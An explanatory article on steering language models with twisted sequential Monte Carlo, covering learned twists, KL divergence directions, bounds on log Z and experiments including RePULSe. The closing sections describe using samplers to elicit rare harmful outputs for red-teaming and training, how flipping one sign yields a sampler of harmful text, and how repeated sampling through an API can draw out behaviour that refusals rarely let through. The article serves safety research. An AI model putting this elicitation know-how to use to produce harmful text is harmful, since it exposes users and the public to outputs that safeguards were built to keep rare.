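Best-of-K, for example, draws K complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In the toy example with β = ln 10, the target ends in y 61.9% of the time. Best-of-10 ends in y 77.9% of the time and best-of-30 nearly 99%, so raising K from 10 to 30 moves it further from the target. Choosing among the K responses with probability proportional to exp(βr) instead gives importance sampling, which approaches the target as K grows. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the token with the highest twist, also misses the target, because it returns By every time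 even when the twists are exact.

Neither is a fault if the user wants one high-scoring answer. *LatticeSMC* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026), which steers generators of dance and music, treats sampling and search as separate goals. With 32 particles, returning the best one instead of a weighted draw raised rewards by 0.012 to 0.042. A user who wants outputs as varied as the target distribution needs the weighted draw.

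### Whether learned twists rank the right things

The main practical objection to the method is that a twist network may be accurate in general but still compare particles poorly during resampling. Resampling compares only particles for the same prompt, so any factor of the twist that depends only on the prompt multiplies all their weights equally and cancels.

A variation on the toy model shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose we add a second prompt that makes y a thousand times rarer after either first token. A network that has learned only the average difference between the two prompts explains 90% of the variance in log ψ across the four combinations of prompt and first token. But it is useless for resampling because it gives A and B the same twist for each prompt.

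Wang and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a real generator. They used a small diffusion model that turns music into dance in five-second chunks, with a reward for repeating the movements of two chunks earlier, and trained a network on rollouts to predict the future reward. The network's predictions explained 90% of the variance across prompts. But among particles for the same prompt, their correlation with a much more compute-intensive estimate from 16 rollouts per particle was −0.04 after the first chunk and 0.35 after the second. The network's typical error in the log weight was 4.3, which is a factor of about 74 in the weight.

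With 32 particles, resampling only on the rewards of finished chunks gave a reward of 0.924, and using this network lowered it to 0.871. In a larger model, with 38 million parameters instead of 4 million, the reward fell by only 0.018. The estimate that took far more computation raised the reward by 0.058, so good twists would have helped. But versions that took less, with up to four rollouts per particle, did worse than using the same computation for more particles.

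This result suggests a risk for language models but doesn't test them directly, since the generator was small and produced movement, and the network learned by regression rather than CTL. CTL also avoids one cause of the failure. Any part of log ψ that depends only on the prompt cancels between the positive and negative terms, so the network isn't rewarded for learning it. But removing that part may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on weights compared within each set of particles, its correlation with the compute-intensive estimate was still only 0.01. They attribute much of the difficulty to noise in the rollouts, and CTL's approximate positive samples are noisy too. Zhao and colleagues used a single fixed prompt in each of their toxicity and product-review experiments, so those results don't show whether one twist network can rank partial responses well across many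 prompts.

How much a twist can help also depends on how much the opening of a response determines its ending. In the toy model, the first token explains 27% of the variance in whether a response ends in y. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring this share for each prompt with base-model rollouts before adding look-ahead. For a reward that measured how well music matched its text prompt, the share was 47% after the first of four chunks. That reward can score unfinished music, so they used the partial score in place of a learned twist. This raised the final reward by 0.020 over weighting only at the end. A developer whose toxicity classifier gives sensible scores to unfinished stories could do the same. The intermediate scores cancel just as twists do, so poor scores make the sampler less efficient but don't change its target.

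## What the view implies for steering models, and the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights once, while twisted sampling leaves them unchanged and uses more computation on every response. If both aim at the same target distribution σ, a developer can compare them by measuring how far each method's responses are from σ. Zhao and colleagues present this evaluation as a second use for their sampler, and their experiments compare PPO with twist functions this way.

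### Two ways to miss a target

The measured distance depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In the toy target where every response must end in y, Ay has probability 0.286 and By has 0.714. The table scores four models q against this target.

| Model q | KL(q ‖ σ) | KL(σ ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Always By | 0.336 | infinite |
| By 99%, Ay 1% | 0.290 | 0.725 |
| Base model with a final x forbidden (Ay 80%, By 20%) | 0.569 | 0.615 |
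| Base model | infinite | 1.966 |

KL(q ‖ σ) is an average over the model's own responses. A model that always answers By never produces Ay, so the average doesn't include the missing Ay responses and the score is only 0.336. KL(σ ‖ q) is an average over the target's responses, 28.6% of which are Ay, so it is infinite if the model can't produce Ay. If the model gives Ay just 1% of the time, KL(σ ‖ q) falls to 0.725, while KL(q ‖ σ) changes much less. The base model can produce every response the target allows, but 86% of its responses end in x, which the target rules out.

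Researchers call KL(q ‖ σ) mode-seeking, because a model that can't match the whole target often lowers it by concentrating on one of the target's peaks, or modes. They call KL(σ ‖ q) mass-covering, because it is low only when the model puts some probability everywhere the target does. PPO minimises the mode-seeking divergence, so it can reach a low value even if the model stops producing some acceptable kinds of response. This is a problem for a tester who wants examples of every way a model can misbehave, because developers can't correct failures the tester didn't find.

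### Measuring the distance with bounds on log Z

Both divergences contain the logarithm of the partition function:

KL(q ‖ σ) = E_q[ log q(s) − log p0(s)φ(s) ] + log Z,

KL(σ ‖ q) = E_σ[ log p0(s)φ(s) − log q(s) ] − log Z.

For the model that always answers By, the average in the first line is −log 0.10, or 2.3026. Adding log Z, which is −1.9661, gives the 0.336 in the table. A developer can rank two models against the same target without knowing log Z, since it shifts both scores equally, but needs log Z to tell whether the better model is close to the target or only closer than the other.

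The sampler's estimate of Z is correct on average. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the average logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on log Z. In the toy model, let the proposal be the base model with a final x forbidden. Ay then has importance weight 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and By has 0.10/0.2 = 0.5. The average log weight is −2.54, below the true log Z of −1.97. Averaging the weights of ten samples before taking the logarithm raises the bound to −2.06.

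Replacing one of the ten samples with an exact sample from the target gives an upper bound. The target gives more probability to responses with large weights, so the average logarithm is now too high, at −1.88. The true value must lie between −2.06 and −1.88.

The exact sample is necessary because a sampler's own output may not show what it has missed. A proposal that always produced Ay would give a weight of 0.04 every time, so the estimates would all agree but be wrong. An exact target sample is By 71% of the time, and since this proposal can't produce By, its weight is infinite and so is the upper bound.

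*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general recipe for such bounds. It is the longer version of the 2022 paper on which Makhzani is the last author. The recipe treats all of a sampler's random choices as one large sample, with its own proposal and target. The average log weight under the proposal is a lower bound on log Z, and the average under the target is an upper bound. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues used the recipe to measure how strongly two random variables depend on each other, which also requires a log partition function.

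Zhao and colleagues apply the recipe to sequential Monte Carlo, where the random choices include which particles the sampler copies. For the upper bound, they replace one particle with an exact target sample and guarantee that it survives every resampling step, while the other particles proceed as usual. The difference between the two bounds also limits how far the sampler's output can be from the target. In the toy calculation, the two KL divergences between the ten-sample method's output and the target sum to at most 0.18.

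These bounds are useful for safety. If φ is an indicator for some rare bad behaviour, Z is the probability that the base model produces it, so an upper bound on Z is an upper bound on the risk. But calculating that bound requires an exact sample of the behaviour, so the method can't rule out a failure that nobody has sampled. The main comparisons in the 2024 paper used exact samples. For a more extreme toxicity target, which raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power, there were no exact samples, and the paper could only show an example of the output.

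### The 2024 experiments

The experiments used models that were small even for 2024. For toxic stories and infilling, Zhao and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. For product reviews, they used GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI model.

The first experiment tested whether the sampler could find rare outputs, in this case stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Simple importance sampling from the base model generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists produced tight bounds on log Z given enough samples, and putting the twists into the proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer. Once the twists were in the proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt.

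This result bears on an objection in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, which calls sampling an ineffective estimator for low-probability events and instead uses gradients from the model that scores the text. The objection holds for samples from the base model, but a proposal distribution trained to produce the rare responses more often can avoid much of the problem, at least when there is enough training signal.

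The main comparison scored six methods by their divergence from the target. CTL, SIXO, FUDGE and the method from reinforcement learning learn twists. PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG) train a model to generate responses directly, and DPG minimises the mass-covering divergence. Each pair of numbers below lists KL(q ‖ σ) first and KL(σ ‖ q) second, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
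|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Twists by reinforcement learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest mode-seeking divergence and CTL had the lowest mass-covering divergence, as their training objectives would suggest. A developer who compared only mode-seeking divergence would have chosen PPO and missed its weaker coverage. CTL's mass-covering divergence was only slightly lower than DPG's, so this task is better evidence that the choice of divergence matters than that CTL is the best way to minimise the mass-covering one. On reviews, CTL had the lowest divergence in both directions, though PPO's results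 were uncertain, with a margin of 0.31 on its score of 1.04.

For infilling, the model had to write 15 tokens leading into a fixed 10-token continuation, and scores were averaged over 2,000 continuations. DPG performed clearly better in both directions. It could learn directly from exact target samples, while CTL also needed approximate negative samples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and CTL when they are not.

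Even DPG was far from the infilling target. Its mass-covering divergence of 4.90 means a typical target response was about 130 times less probable under the trained model than under the target. For CTL, the divergence was 8.87, which is a factor of about 7,100. Drawing more samples narrows the gap slowly, because Brekelmans and colleagues proved that K samples can tighten the upper bound from simple importance sampling by at most log K. Closing CTL's gap this way would take at least 7,100 samples per response.

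All these scores measure a single draw from each method's proposal, without resampling, so they compare what the methods learned. A full sampler with many particles could come closer to the target.

### Whether a closer match gives better answers

A small divergence matters only if it is associated with better output. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested this connection on four tasks. Their potentials combine a grammar, where the task needs one, with a slower check, such as running an unfinished program to see whether it crashes. These checks work on partial responses, so they replace learned twists.

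With ten particles, the full method raised accuracy from 0.063 to 0.419 at inferring a planner's goal, from 0.213 to 0.407 at writing data science code, and from 0.531 to 0.620 at writing database queries. It also raised a drug-likeness score for generated molecules from 0.132 to 0.577. The data science task used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and the others used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion.

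Much of this gain comes from the checks, which supply information that plain sampling from the model doesn't use. To isolate the effect of better inference, Loula and colleagues took one representative problem per task and compared how close different samplers came to the same posterior. Samplers that corrected their importance weights came closer on all four tasks than one that didn't. The correction also improved accuracy on database queries, but it made no difference on goal inference and molecules once the slower check was in use. Resampling improved the molecules without bringing the sampler measurably closer to the posterior. Closeness to the posterior and output quality often improved together, but each sometimes improved without the other.

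They found further support in the weights. If the posterior captures what makes an answer good, answers with more weight should score better. For the full method, the correlation between weight and score was 0.79 on goal inference, 0.83 on molecules, 0.81 on database queries and 0.37 on data science. The low figure for data science may reflect a weaker target, since a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer.

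These tests measured closeness by a mode-seeking divergence, which can be low even when variety has been lost. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) encountered such a loss in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*. In their task, a user supplies a grammatical tree with blanks for the words, and the language model must fill the blanks to form a fluent sentence. The potential is a parser's probability that the sentence has the requested tree. A similar parser that reads only the text so far serves as the twist.

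They measured success by F1, which scores the overlap between the requested tree and the tree of the finished sentence, where 100 is a perfect match. GPT2-large scored 12.31 without control. Sequential Monte Carlo with 20 particles drawn from the base model raised this to 28.26. With a proposal that also used the part of speech required at each position, GPT2-large scored 93.69 with just six particles. Llama3-8B rose from 35.33 to about 93. GPT-4 scored 53.27 after seeing five examples in its prompt.

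Most of the improvement for GPT2-large thus came from the proposal, which also restricted the vocabulary and made the sentences repetitive. Reweighting six particles can do little to correct this, and no number of particles can bring back a word the proposal excludes. A high F1 score doesn't reflect this lack of variety, because it measures only the sentences the system produces.

### Steering agents without access to their weights

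Twist-induced proposals need the model's next-token probabilities, which companies often don't release. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement for agents that take a series of actions, for example to shop on a website. The prior is the distribution of complete runs by the unmodified agent. A smaller model learns to predict the future reward from a partial run, and the sampler uses these predictions for resampling. The agent can therefore be a model that is available only through a company's API.

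The table gives scores for two OpenAI models on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting objects in a game (TextCraft). AMC is Agentic Monte Carlo with 15 parallel runs.

| Environment | Agent | One run | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
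| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from trying 15 times. AMC usually adds to that improvement, but on TextCraft with GPT-5.1 it did worse than picking the best of 15 independent runs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs were already so good and so similar that the reward predictor had little to learn from, and that the sampler then discarded some good runs.

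They also compared AMC with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the agent's weights. Both methods used the small open model Qwen-2.5-3B as the agent. On SciWorld, AMC overtook published GRPO results at 25 runs per task. This fits the idea that training and sampling are two ways to reach the same target, though sampling needs extra runs on every task.

This evidence supports the posterior view only indirectly. The scores come from the highest-reward run in each set, so they measure how well the method finds high-reward runs rather than how closely its runs match the posterior. The predictor also learns the average future reward instead of the exponential average that the exact weights require. Copying a partial run also requires copying the state of its environment, which is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible once an agent has acted in the real world.

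### Sampling bad outputs in order to remove them

In October 2025, Makhzani's three co-authors on the 2024 paper used its methods, without him, to make harmful outputs rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces bad responses less often, so progress on the remaining failures slows. Even a one-in-a-million failure matters when there are billions of user queries.

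Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the failures. The second model's target is the main model's current distribution multiplied by exp(−βr), so it favours low-reward responses that the main model might still give. The main model then receives ordinary reinforcement learning updates on its own responses, plus updates that directly lower the probability of the bad responses the second model finds.

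Suppose that Ay is the only bad response in the toy model, with a reward of −1, that every other response has a reward of 0, and that β is ln 100. Even if training has already reduced Ay to one response in a thousand, it makes up 9% of the second model's target, so a good approximation to that target would produce Ay in about 9% of draws. The second model trains on a mass-covering objective, a variant of CTL, because training doesn't directly correct any kind of bad response that the second model misses.

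In a small test with DistilGPT2, responses were only two tokens long, so the exact probability of a listed bad word could be calculated. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly and then levelled off, while RePULSe lowered it much further with nearly the same average reward. In larger tests with SmolLM-135M-Instruct (responses of up to 20 tokens) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (up to 100), RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance, including the KL penalty, and the frequency of very low rewards. It also appeared to make automated attacks succeed less often, though that test used only ten prompts.

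Each RePULSe training step took about twice as much computation as a step of the standard methods. For a fair comparison, every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often. It still did better, but the KL penalties were strong, with weights of 0.2 and 2, and the models were close to the end of useful training. With weaker penalties, models improved for longer, and the standard methods did much better because of their extra updates. In the two larger tests, the same reward model was used to guide training and to identify bad outputs, so the results don't show that RePULSe reduces the kinds of failures that the reward model doesn't detect.

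### The same sampler with a harmful target

RePULSe's second model is a hazard because it is meant to produce outputs the main model should avoid. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could cause serious harm if someone stole or released it. But they add that reinforcement learning with a negated reward can already produce a similar model, so the method generally adds no new kind of danger.

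According to the 2024 paper's impact statement, changing one sign turns a method for sampling harmless text into one for sampling harmful text, and every tool for reaching the target still works. More accurate inference therefore makes the choice of target, and control over who chooses it, more important.

Zhao and colleagues see the misuse risk as coming mainly from people who have a model's weights. Agentic Monte Carlo steers an agent using only repeated access to its outputs, so steering doesn't always require the weights. A company that offers such access can still refuse requests or watch for suspicious patterns. But someone who can sample many times and select among the outputs can draw out rare behaviour, so a low failure rate in ordinary use gives limited protection.
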